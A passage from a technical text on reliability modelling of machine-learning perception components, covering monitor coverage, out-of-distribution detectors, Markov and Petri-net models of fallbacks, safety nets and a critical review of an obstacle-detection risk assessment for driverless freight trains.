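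Nagy, Graics and colleagues (2020), in *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models*, found it impossible to describe the full behaviour of a car's power-steering unit in a fault tree. The unit has two microcontrollers with three sensors each. A sensor can shut down, which the electronics always detect, or it can drift and keep delivering plausible but wrong values. If two of a microcontroller's sensors drift, they outvote the third and the car steers itself. If both microcontrollers stop, the driver only loses power assistance. The second microcontroller protects against loss of assistance but roughly doubles the chance of self-steering, because two drifting sensors on either microcontroller are enough to cause it. A simplified fault tree for the unit needed 92 gates.

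A learned component usually fails as a drifting sensor does, by continuing to produce outputs that look normal but are wrong. The system's safety therefore depends mainly on how many of these wrong outputs the monitor catches.

### What a monitor catches

Monitor coverage, c, is the probability that the monitor raises a flag when the learned component is wrong. If the component is wrong with probability p, the probability of an undetected error is p(1 − c). The false alarm probability, f, is the probability of a flag when the component is right. With p = 0.01, c = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the monitor reduces undetected errors from 10 to 1 in 1,000 inputs. It also flags about 50 correct outputs, so only 15 per cent of its flags indicate a real error.

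Many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that a network works well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested this theory in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images, which showed new kinds of object, had been blurred, brightened or pixelated, or contained small changes designed to fool a network. With two network architectures, this gave 54 cases. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector that flags all of these and no others.

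Such a detector would score perfectly on any benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but its median coverage of the networks' errors was below 0.93 for new kinds of object and lower for the other images. The errors it missed were on familiar images.

In practice the coverage could be far lower, because it depends on the operational profile. One of the networks classified 93.7 per cent of familiar images correctly, and any network is wrong about an object for which it has no category. If half of all inputs show such objects, a perfect detector of those objects covers 94 per cent of this network's errors. If one input in a hundred does, the coverage is 14 per cent, because most errors are then on familiar images.

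The perfect detector also caused false alarms. The same network was still right on 80 per cent of moderately brightened images, so flagging them all discards four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether the task was to find unfamiliar images or wrong answers. A simple version of one monitor, which flags any image whose features lie outside the ranges seen in training, detected 75 per cent of the network's errors on average. This rose to 77 per cent when the researchers left out the training images that the network misclassified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also evaluates monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct ones, which is the figure required for a fault tree.

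A different kind of monitor looks for changes across many inputs. Aslansefat (2023), in *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation*, develops one called SafeML, which measures the statistical distance between the training data and the data in operation. For each feature, a curve can show the share of values below each point. A large gap between the curves for the training data and recent inputs indicates that conditions have changed. Aslansefat applied the method to artificial patterns, network intrusion data and German traffic signs.

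The method is practical in service because it needs no correct labels. It does need a batch of inputs to compare, so it can detect the arrival of fog but not a single odd-looking pallet. It also measures changes in the inputs, which may not cause errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends detecting both single unfamiliar inputs and gradual shifts, and also monitoring the sensors, the data flow and the model's response time.

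### A model with three states

The tractor's network is reliable inside its operating domain and poor outside it. A monitor detects when the tractor has left the domain, for example because fog has come in, and a remote driver then takes control. The system is always in one of three states:

- I, inside the domain, with the network in control
- U, outside the domain and unnoticed, with the network still in control
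- F, on fallback, with the remote driver in control

The following numbers are again invented. The tractor leaves the domain at a rate of 0.01 per hour. The monitor flags an exit at a rate of δ per hour, so it takes 1/δ hours on average. The remote driver hands control back at a rate of 1 per hour. Obstacles appear at a rate of 0.1 per hour. The network misses an obstacle with probability 0.001 inside the domain and 0.3 outside it, and the analyst assumes that the remote driver never misses one.

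In the long run, the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. This gives the balance equations

0.01 × p_I = δ × p_U,
δ × p_U = 1 × p_F,
p_I + p_U + p_F = 1.

The first equation gives p_U = 0.01 p_I/δ, and the first two together give p_F = 0.01 p_I. Inserting both into the third gives

p_I = 1/(1.01 + 0.01/δ).

The hazard rate is the demand rate multiplied by the average miss probability:

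h = 0.1 × (0.001 × p_I + 0.3 × p_U).

If the monitor takes six minutes on average, δ is 10 per hour. Then p_I = 0.9891 and p_U = 0.00099, and the hazard rate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The next table compares this with a slower monitor and a perfect one:

| Average time to notice an exit | Share of time outside and unnoticed | Hazard rate per hour | Part of it that arises outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
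| None | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% |
| 6 minutes | 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 23% |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 75% |

With the slow monitor, the tractor is outside the domain undetected for 1 per cent of the time, and three quarters of the hazardous failures occur during that time. Even an instant monitor leaves a hazard rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, because it does nothing about obstacles that the network misses in clear weather. Guérin and colleagues found the same weakness in their perfect detector. Once the monitor responds within a few minutes, improving the network inside its domain reduces the risk more than a faster monitor could.

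The time an exit goes unnoticed also includes the time the remote driver needs to take control. If that is 30 seconds, the total rises from six minutes to six and a half.

An analyst can also solve the model backwards to get a requirement for the monitor. If the hazard rate may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, the monitor and the driver together must respond within about 20 minutes on average.

That average can conceal a blind spot. *Monitizer* (2024), which describes a tool for designing and comparing monitors, notes that a monitor can perform well on one kind of unfamiliar input and badly on another. Take a monitor that flags nine exits in ten after six minutes but never reacts to wet snow, which causes the tenth. If snow keeps the tractor outside its domain for ten hours, the average unnoticed time is

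0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 hours,

and the hazard rate is 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The tractor would be slightly safer with a monitor that took an hour to detect every kind of exit. Testing a monitor on many kinds of weather is therefore more useful than measuring its speed on one.

### False alarms and an imperfect fallback

A false alarm moves the system from I to F when nothing is wrong. Adding this transition at a rate of 0.1 per hour raises the share of time on fallback from 1 to 10 per cent. With the six-minute monitor, the hazard rate falls from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

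The model assumes a perfect fallback, so false alarms seem to make the tractor safer, and a monitor that always raised a flag would seem best. With a more realistic remote driver, who misses an obstacle with probability 0.005, false alarms increase the hazard rate from 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. In general, a false alarm increases the risk if the fallback's miss probability is higher than the network's average while the network is in control, which is 0.0013 here.

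The system also loses function while it is on fallback. A port can tolerate a tractor that needs a remote driver for a tenth of the day, although it has to employ the driver. In an aircraft, losing a function can itself be dangerous, and the analyst then needs a second top event with its own target. A more sensitive monitor makes this loss of function more likely and the other top event less likely, so the analyst needs both calculations to justify the monitor's threshold.

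### A monitor that fails unnoticed

So far the monitor has always worked. If its program crashes and the tractor keeps driving, nobody notices until the next test. Let the monitor fail at a rate of ν per hour, and let technicians test it every T hours by showing it images that should raise a flag. At time t after a test it is dead with probability 1 − e^(−νt). Averaged over the interval between two tests, the share of time that the monitor is dead is

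u = 1 − (1 − e^(−νT))/(νT) ≈ νT/2.

The approximation holds when failures between tests are rare. It reflects the fact that a failure occurs, on average, halfway through the interval.

With a dead monitor, the tractor stays outside its domain until the weather clears, which may take ten hours on average. It then spends 9 per cent of its time outside, and the hazard rate is 2.8 × 10⁻³ per hour, about 22 times the rate with a working monitor. Since the monitor fails far less often than the weather changes, the analyst can simply weight the two hazard rates by u. For a monitor that fails once in 10,000 hours, the results are:

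| Time between tests | Share of time with a dead monitor | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.5% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 hours | 4.8% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 33% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

Testing every 100 hours almost eliminates the problem if the test detects every failure. If the test cannot detect 10% of failures, those failures remain until technicians replace the monitor. With tests every 1,000 hours and replacement every 10,000 hours, they nearly double the time the system runs with a failed monitor.

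A monitor can also become ineffective without breaking down. Guérin and colleagues point out that the ideal monitor depends on the network, because different networks make different errors. After a team retrains the tractor's network, the old monitor may pass its test and still miss many of the new network's errors. The team has to remeasure the monitor's coverage after every change to the network.

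The weighting also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to fail when the tractor leaves its domain. If dirt on one lens can disable both the network and the monitor, the analyst has to model it as a shared cause.

### Order, waiting times and the number of states

In a dynamic fault tree, the dangerous sequence is represented by a priority-AND gate, whose output occurs only if the monitor fails and the tractor then leaves its domain. An analyst can evaluate the gate with a small Markov model. Dividing a system into small models also reduces the number of states. If the 20 parts that together have over a million states form four independent groups of five, four models with 32 states each are enough.

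Aslansefat proposes a hierarchical solution of this kind for dynamic fault trees, based on semi-Markov processes. In such a process, the next state still depends only on the present one, but the time spent in a state can follow any distribution. The method can therefore handle parts that wear out and repairs that always take about the same time.

In the three-state model, the long-run hazard rate depends on the average time spent in each state, not on the shape of these distributions. Each cycle averages 100 hours inside, 0.1 hours outside and 1 hour on fallback, so the share of time outside is 0.1/101.1 = 0.00099, as before. This holds whether every exit lasts exactly six minutes or most last one minute and a few last an hour. The common objection that real rates are not constant therefore matters little here.

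The memoryless assumption matters more when two clocks run at the same time. If an analyst enters a test every 1,000 hours as a constant rate of 0.001 per hour, the average wait between a failure and the next test becomes 1,000 hours instead of the real 500, because a memoryless process keeps no record of when the last test was. The model then shows the monitor as dead 9.1 per cent of the time instead of 4.8 per cent. A rate of 0.002 per hour corrects most of this error.

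Distributions also matter for a single mission. Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *SafeDrones*, recalculate a drone's failure probability during flight. Their fault tree has "complex basic events", each of which contains a small model instead of a fixed probability. One is a semi-Markov model of the battery with four charge levels, and another describes the motors and their arrangement. When a sensor reports a low battery or a failed motor, the program restarts the model from the corresponding state. For the processor it uses the Arrhenius equation, which relates lifetime to temperature:

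lifetime = reference lifetime × e^(−(E/k)(1/T_ref − 1/T)),

where E is an activation energy, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvins. With the published values of 0.3 electron-volts and 1,000 hours at 29 °C, a processor at 60 °C lasts about 340 hours on average.

The researchers tested this on a four-rotor drone that used a neural network to find power poles from a height of about 50 metres. The program updated the failure probability every second and would have ordered an emergency landing if it exceeded 0.9. In the flight without faults, the probability stayed below this threshold. It rose sharply when the battery fell below 75 per cent because the model has only four charge levels.

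The threshold is far too high for an aircraft over people. It is also unclear why the published analysis assumes a mission of about 800 hours when the inspection took 750 seconds. At the reference temperature, the probability that the processor fails is 0.55 within 800 hours, but about 0.0002 within 750 seconds. The worked tree also has no event for pole detector errors, so the network could miss every pole without changing the calculated failure probability. Such an event would be easy to add, with the distance from SafeML as its sensor reading, but someone would first have to find out how the probability of a miss depends on that distance.

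### Petri nets and networks that restart

A Petri net is a more compact way to draw a model with many states. It consists of places, shown as circles, and transitions, shown as bars or rectangles. Tokens in the places show the current state, and a transition "fires" by removing tokens from one place and adding them to another. *Assessing Redundancy Strategies to Improve Availability in Virtualized System Architectures* (2025) gives a small example in which one token moves between the places "On" and "Off", and the system's availability is the probability that the token is in "On". In a stochastic Petri net, the delay before a transition fires is random. Some versions also allow fixed delays, which suit periodic tests. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) notes that Petri nets combined with simulation can also represent staggered tests, imperfect tests and a system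 that is unavailable during testing.

Mendonça, Machida and Völp (2023), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*, use a Petri net for several networks that vote on what a vehicle's sensors show. Each network is a token in one of three places:

1. A healthy network gives wrong outputs with probability p.
2. A fault in memory or an attack can compromise it, which raises this probability to p′.
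3. A compromised network eventually stops working, and a repair makes it healthy again.

The designers counter the second condition with rejuvenation, which means reloading a network from a safe copy at fixed intervals. The mechanism cannot distinguish compromised networks from healthy ones, so it randomly picks which one to reload. If two of six working networks are compromised, it picks a compromised one with probability 1/3.

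The model gives the long-run probability π of every combination of i healthy, j compromised and k stopped networks. Multiplying each by the reliability R of the vote in that combination gives the expected reliability:

E(R) = Σ π(i, j, k) × R(i, j, k).

Because the tokens are interchangeable, six networks in three conditions have only 28 combinations instead of 729.

Mendonça and colleagues compare a system of four networks without rejuvenation with a system of six that uses it. The first system needs three matching correct outputs out of four to tolerate one compromised network. The second needs four out of six because it must also tolerate one network being absent while it reloads. They report that rejuvenation can improve reliability by more than 13 per cent, but the second system also has two more networks, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from rejuvenation alone.

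Rejuvenation cannot correct a performance insufficiency either. A network that never learned to recognise people on the ground will still miss them after a restart. The benefit of rejuvenation depends on how often faults and attacks compromise networks, and Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that most of their parameters are "hard to find in the literature", so they estimated some.

Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, extended this work with traffic-sign images, deliberately damaged networks and a driving simulator. Their rejuvenation mechanism can also replace a network with a different one, which could help against errors that remain after a restart. They found that using several networks with rejuvenation can produce correct outputs more often and make driving safer despite faults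 and attacks. They consider the voter and the rejuvenation mechanism simple enough to assume that neither ever fails.

One of their results is surprising at first: two networks can be more reliable than three. A formula that they quote for three equally accurate networks helps to explain it. If each network is wrong with probability p, and another shares a given error with probability α, a majority vote is wrong with probability

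(3α − 2α²) × p.

At α = 0.5, the default in Mendonça and colleagues' model, this equals p, so the vote is no better than a single network. Two networks that must agree are both wrong with probability αp, half the error rate of a single network. But with p = 0.05 they also disagree on 5 per cent of inputs, and the voter then gives no answer. Wen and colleagues treat such a skipped decision as safe, but mention that a real system would limit the number of skips in a row. A tractor that brakes only on a confirmed obstacle would miss the obstacle during a run of skips, so the analyst must count such a run as a failure.

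Petri nets are compact but can be hard to read. *Abridged Petri Nets* (2013) proposes a simpler notation because even a fairly simple system can need a complicated stochastic net. Its example has two units and one repair crew. In a million simulated runs, at least one unit was working 98.1 per cent of the time, but at least one had an undetected failure 13.9 per cent of the time, which the first figure alone does not reveal.

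Forsberg and colleagues describe another way to handle complicated models. The revised aviation guideline ARP4761A introduces model-based safety analysis, in which software derives minimal cut sets, failure sequences and probabilities from a model of how failures spread through the system. This method is supposed to be able to replace fault trees and Markov analysis, but Forsberg and colleagues would still draw a conventional fault tree once the design is stable, at least for discussions with customers and authorities.

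### Safety nets: a monitor with complete coverage

In one special case, engineers can build a monitor that catches every error and raises no false alarms. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for simplified versions of a future aircraft collision-avoidance system. Engineers have calculated the best advice to the pilot for every situation on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

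A safety net corrects these entries in three steps:

1. Train the network on the whole table. There are no separate test data, because the network only has to memorise a finite table.
2. Run it on every grid point and store the correct advice for each point where it is wrong.
3. In flight, look in this store first, and use the network only if the store contains no entry.

One system advises turns and the other advises climbs and descents:

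| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections in the store, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both systems fit into the memory of current hardware and answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation. Christensen and colleagues call the percentages in the third row network coverage, which differs from monitor coverage. The monitor here is the store, and it covers 100 per cent of errors at the grid points however bad the network is, although a worse network requires a larger store.

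In a fault tree, the event "the network gives the wrong advice at a grid point" therefore has probability zero, apart from breakdowns and implementation faults. The table itself may still give poor advice, and a sensor may report the wrong distance. Rounding also introduces error, because real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point and the system uses the nearest one. The grid for turns has 41 values for each angle, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding by half that spacing, 4.5 degrees, shifts an aircraft at the maximum distance of 56,000 feet sideways by about 4,400 feet. The original table-based system interpolates between grid points instead. An earlier safety net by other researchers used formal proofs to cover continuous regions, but only for one value of the time to the closest approach.

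The full collision-avoidance system would need a much larger store. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of the system that handles turns, compared with 53,792 in their simplified version. The method is impossible for the tractor's camera, because an image of only 64 black or white pixels has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible forms and nobody has a table of the correct answers. Such a component needs a monitor, and the monitor's coverage is uncertain.

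### Rates that nobody has measured

The three-state model needs six numbers, and the tractor's operator could estimate only some of them from ordinary records. The operator can use logs to estimate how often obstacles appear and how long the remote driver stays in control, and tests to estimate the miss probability inside the domain. The rate of exits from the domain is harder to estimate because the log contains only the exits that the monitor flagged. The miss probability outside the domain is also hard to estimate because it is an average over fog, snow and conditions that nobody has thought of.

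With the six-minute monitor, the part of the hazard rate that arises outside the domain is approximately

demand rate × exit rate × unnoticed time × miss probability outside.

An error in any factor changes their product in the same proportion. If the exit rate, the unnoticed time and the miss probability are each three times as high as the analyst believes, the hazard rate is 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour instead of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. If each is a third of the assumed value, the hazard rate is still 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The model therefore gives a firm lower limit on the hazard rate but leaves the upper limit very uncertain.

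The model also uses the same demand rate in every state. If people walk across the yard five times as often in fog because they cannot see the tractors coming, the contribution from outside the domain is five times what the model gives.

Adding states makes this problem worse because each new transition needs another rate. The driverless freight train study combines a Markov chain with a fault tree and also depends on measured inputs. For the tractor, the most useful measurement would be an independent record of exits. The port could compare its tractors' logs with weather station data and count how often they drove in fog without a flag, and for how long. This would supply both the exit rate and the unnoticed time for fog, but not for conditions the station does not record.

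## A fault tree and a Markov model together: obstacle detection for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) combines a fault tree, statistical tests and a Markov model to estimate how often a driverless freight train would overlook an obstacle. The train has no staff on board, which railway engineers call grade of automation 4. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on closed lines where unexpected obstacles are not a concern. The freight train would use the ordinary European network, where a car can stand on a level crossing and people can walk onto the track. The signalling system keeps other trains out of its way, so the detector has to detect all other obstacles.

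The top event is that the detector reports "no obstacle" when there is one. Gleirscher and colleagues allow a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 3, because a freight train that hits something endangers fewer people than a passenger train. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, expands the study and adds that a train with dangerous goods would still need a driver, at least as a supervisor. Both publications cover speeds only up to 120 km/h because the researchers knew of no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

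### A module with two channels

The detector consists of modules with two channels each. Channel n uses a neural network, and channel c uses conventional image processing without any learning. Each channel has its own camera, processor board, wiring and power supply. A voter compares the two channels' reports and takes the safer one. It reports an obstacle if either channel does, and it uses the shorter distance if both report one at different distances. If the channels disagree for long, the voter also reports a fault.

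The researchers call this a two-out-of-two design because the train may proceed only if both channels report a clear track. A fault tree represents it with an AND gate, since the system misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it.

The fault tree for one module has two main branches. In the first, the channels disagree and a brief hardware fault makes the voter mishandle the disagreement. In the second, either both channels fail at once, through their cameras or the programs that interpret the images, or the voter passes on a wrong result even though the channels agree.

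The tree includes no probability for design mistakes in the voter, the wiring or the processors. The researchers require developers to build these to SIL 4 and assume that no such mistakes remain. They make an exception for the programs that interpret images in both channels. This is reasonable because conventional image processing also misses some obstacles, even when its code has no faults.

### The coupon-collector test

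To estimate how often the network misses an obstacle, Gleirscher and colleagues first divide the images that it recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can gradually change into the other without the network's answer changing on the way. For the conventional channel, a class contains all images that take the same path through the program.

The researchers then ask whether there is another class of obstacles that the network does not recognise. They borrow a method from the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random coupons a collector needs to complete a set. If class i turns up with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

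E(X) = ∫ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x))(1 − e^(−p₂x)) … (1 − e^(−pₗx))] dx, from x = 0 to infinity,

where l is the number of classes. The test goes as follows:

1. Draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every known class has appeared.
2. If many images fit no class, retrain the network and start again.
3. Repeat the run many times to find a number of draws that is almost always enough.
4. Assume that one more class exists, with probability p_u, and calculate how much testing would almost certainly reveal it.
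5. Do that much testing. If the extra class does not appear, conclude that the known classes are complete.

With ten equally likely classes, a run takes 29 draws on average. Adding a hidden class with a probability of 0.001 raises the average to about 1,000, and nearly all of those draws are spent waiting for the hidden class. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 draws.

The method needs as many samples as a direct test, although the researchers present it as an alternative for cases where errors are rare and direct testing needs very large samples. The hidden class consists of obstacles that the network classifies as "no obstacle", so drawing one means observing a miss, and the 3,000 draws are the same 3/p that a direct test without failures needs. The test can show only that any missing class is probably rarer than p_u, not that the classes are complete. A network that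 misses 4 per cent of obstacles, the figure used later in the study, would produce about 40 misses in 1,000 draws, so it seems very unlikely to pass.

Peleska and colleagues correct much of this. They add up the probabilities of all known classes that the network gets wrong, then add an allowance for classes not yet found. To estimate this allowance, they prefer simulated random draws to the coupon-collector formula, which they now consider "of lesser importance". They calculate that plain sampling would need 367,702 images. They still favour using classes, because images that look varied to a person may all exercise the same parts of a network.

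Peleska and colleagues evaluated the method for finding classes only on handwritten digits, since there was no public database of railway obstacles. Judging by the image counts, three of the digits stood for obstacles and the other seven for a clear track. The network classified 52 obstacles as a clear track. They divide this by all 10,000 test images and report an error rate of 0.52 per cent. The fault tree needs the share of obstacles missed, which is about 1.7 per cent if the test set has the same mix of digits as the training set. They also write that the results demonstrate the network's suitability for a freight train's detection system, which is far too much to conclude from handwritten digits.

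### Testing the channels for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues propose checking whether the two channels miss obstacles independently by comparing the reasons for each channel's answers. The engineers run both channels on the same images and use an existing algorithm to identify the pixels that were essential for each answer. They record these pixels as two grids and apply a chi-squared test, which compares how often combinations of results occur with how often they would occur if the results were independent. If the test finds dependence, the engineers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, the researchers conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

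Two channels can use different parts of an image and still fail on the same obstacles, so that conclusion doesn't follow. The network might recognise a car by its wheels and the conventional program by its outline, but at dusk both disappear. Suppose that 2 per cent of obstacles have so little contrast that each channel misses them with probability 0.9, and that each misses 2.2 per cent of the others. Each channel still misses 4 per cent of all obstacles, but the probability that both miss the same obstacle is 0.017, about ten times the 0.0016 obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates.

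The test may also reject good channels. If both channels work, they should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle. When the obstacle is on the left, the marked pixels will be on the left in both grids, so the grids will be dependent even if the channels' rare misses are independent.

Counting the misses themselves is simpler and answers the right question. In the example with low-contrast obstacles, 10,000 obstacles would produce about 167 joint misses instead of the 16 expected under independence. A chi-squared test on these counts would give a statistic of about 1,500, where 3.8 is enough to reject independence at the usual 5 per cent level. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses a related measure, error consistency, to compare the errors of networks and people image by image:

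κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of images on which both channels are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. A κ of 0 means that the channels agree no more often than they would by chance. In the example, c_obs is 0.953, c_exp is 0.923 and κ is 0.39. The two shares are close because both channels are right most of the time, even though joint misses are ten times more frequent than under independence.

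### What the Markov chain adds

Gleirscher and colleagues next describe one processing cycle of a module as a Markov model. Each state records each channel's progress, its data and the voter's decision. The data can have three values: no obstacle, obstacle, or input degraded by conditions such as dense fog. Both channels sense, interpret and transmit before the voter acts. When channel n interprets an image of an obstacle, the model moves to a correct result at rate (1 − p_n)λ and to a wrong one at rate p_nλ, where p_n is the channel's error probability and λ its processing speed.

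A program called a probabilistic model checker works through all the states and calculates the probability of ending in one that counts as a miss. The researchers use a parametric version, which keeps p_n and p_c (the error probability of channel c) as symbols and returns a formula instead of a number, so anyone with better measurements can insert them later without rebuilding the model. From the formula, the researchers found that the probability of a miss is practically p_n × p_c and that sensor and voter faults have no significant effect on it.

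An AND gate would have given almost the same answer. The model covers a single cycle, so the processing speed λ cancels out. The chance of a wrong result is p_nλ divided by p_nλ + (1 − p_n)λ, which equals p_n. Unlike a model with a monitor and a fallback, this one does not represent fog that lasts for hours or a camera that waits for repair. It is mainly useful for checking that the fault tree has not left out a combination of faults.

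For the numbers, the researchers cite published error rates, conclude that neither channel can currently get below 0.02, and assume 0.04 for both. They also assume that an obstacle or degraded input occurs twice in 24 hours. If every such demand is an obstacle and all failures are independent, the results are:

| Number of modules | Calculation | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
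| 2 | 2/24 × 0.0016² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The figure for three modules agrees with the published one, but the figure for one module does not. The original paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which the later report corrects to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The plotted miss probabilities for one module do not fit a simple product either. For channel errors between 0.02 and 0.1, the product ranges from 0.0004 to 0.01, while the paper gives 0.0016 to 0.005 and the later report gives 0.0001 to 0.005.

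The discrepancy may arise because the model generates an obstacle on half of the demands and degraded input on the other half, and nearly always detects the degraded input. The miss probability per demand would then be half the product of the channel error probabilities. That gives 0.005 at the upper end, as plotted, and 0.0008 for channel errors of 0.04. Multiplying 0.0008 by 2/24 gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, close to the original figure. This explanation doesn't account for the lower end of either range. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether three modules meet the target.

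The unit of the 0.04 is a more serious problem. The model treats it as an error probability per processing cycle, and the later report assumes ten cycles per second, but the demand rate is the rate at which obstacles occur. At 120 km/h the train travels only 3.3 metres between cycles, so it normally has many chances to detect each obstacle. If misses were independent from image to image, the calculation would greatly overstate the risk. If misses persist across images, as with the hard signs in the braking alert, an error rate per image is the wrong input.

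### Three modules

One module's hazard rate exceeds the target by a factor of more than 1,000, so the researchers combine three modules and add another voter. The train brakes as soon as the modules no longer agree that the track is clear. It therefore hits an undetected obstacle only if all six channels miss it. At the resulting hazard rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a single train driving continuously would hit an undetected obstacle about once in 330,000 years.

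The margin is so large that the detector would still meet the target if each channel missed 10 per cent of obstacles. This should make an analyst suspicious, because almost all of the improvement comes from multiplying the channels' miss probabilities.

The formula also has no term for the second voter. If that voter turned a correct warning into "no obstacle" on more than about one demand in 800,000, those failures alone would exceed the target. Peleska and colleagues acknowledge that adding modules does not protect against voter faults. They assume developers build the voter to SIL 4, and they leave a redundant voter to future work.

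### If the modules share some failures

Gleirscher and colleagues describe the three modules as independent, "that is, differently trained and with different image recognition software". As Eckhardt and Lee showed for conventional programs, separate development does not make failures independent. The beta-factor model gives an idea of the consequences. If a share β of each module's failures affects all three at once, the hazard rate is

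h = 2/24 × [β × 0.0016 + ((1 − β) × 0.0016)³].

| Share of module failures common to all three | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1/290 |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times |
| 5% | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 67 times |

If 5 per cent of module failures affect all three modules, the hazard rate is almost 20,000 times the published result. To meet the target, that share must be no more than about 0.08 per cent, or one failure in 1,300. Modules that contain different kinds of software may share fewer failures than the traffic-sign networks in the Tsukuba experiment, but a claim that the share is this low would need very strong evidence.

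Dependence inside a module has a much smaller effect. With a β of 0.1 between its two channels, a module misses a fraction 0.0053 of obstacles, as in the earlier beta-factor example, but three independent modules of this kind would still achieve 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well within the target. The researchers propose a test for dependence within modules, which the design can tolerate, but merely assume independence between modules, where a small error is enough to miss the target.

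Testing that assumption directly would be very slow. Under the target, all three modules may miss the same obstacle on at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of demands. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets this target would take about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. If each train met two obstacles a day, a fleet of 1,000 trains would need more than three years of continuous operation.

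### Bad weather and other shared causes

The researchers consider bad weather the only unavoidable common cause of failure in the two channels. They expect at least one channel to detect it from the camera images and trigger an emergency stop. In dense fog, consecutive images look identical and contain no clear shapes, and in a snowstorm or sandstorm they look like random noise.

This may work when the cameras can see almost nothing. Light fog, rain, dusk and a low sun are more dangerous because the images still show rails, trees and buildings. The cameras may then not report a fault, even though a person on the track may be hard to see.

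The cameras must also recognise bad weather extremely reliably. Suppose that 1 per cent of obstacles appear in weather that makes all six channels miss them. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the system can meet its target only if the cameras fail to recognise such weather in no more than about one in 8,300 cases.

The six channels share other causes of failure besides weather. They all use visible-light cameras that look along the same track, and the modules may also share training data and a definition of what counts as an obstacle, including how close to the rails it must be.

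Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or laser scanners to reduce the hazard rate further. Different types of sensor seem necessary because the hazard rate depends so much on shared failures.

### The cost of unanimity

A design that proceeds only when all six channels report a clear track stops whenever one of them raises a false alarm. If each channel has a false alarm probability f per cycle, and the alarms are independent, the probability of a needless stop is

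1 − (1 − f)⁶ ≈ 6f.

With f = 0.01, the probability of a false alarm is 5.9 per cent per cycle, and at ten cycles per second the train would brake within about two seconds of setting off. To limit needless stops to one per day of driving, each channel could raise a false alarm on only about one image in five million. A real system would have to detect an obstacle in several images before braking, which would also change the miss probability. The hazard calculation does not include this step.

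Frequent stops are a particular problem for a train without staff. For example, if the detector fails completely, the train makes an emergency stop and waits until someone can take over manually.

Peleska and colleagues propose that agreement between two of the three modules could eventually be enough to keep the train moving. With f = 0.01, this would make needless stops about 50 times rarer per cycle. But the train would then hit an obstacle if any two modules missed it, and with channel errors of 0.04 the hazard rate would be 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than six times the target. The researchers therefore propose the change only if the channels improve. To meet the target, each channel could miss at most 2.5 per cent of obstacles even if all failures were independent, which is close to the 2 per cent limit they consider achievable today.

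### Certification and later railway work

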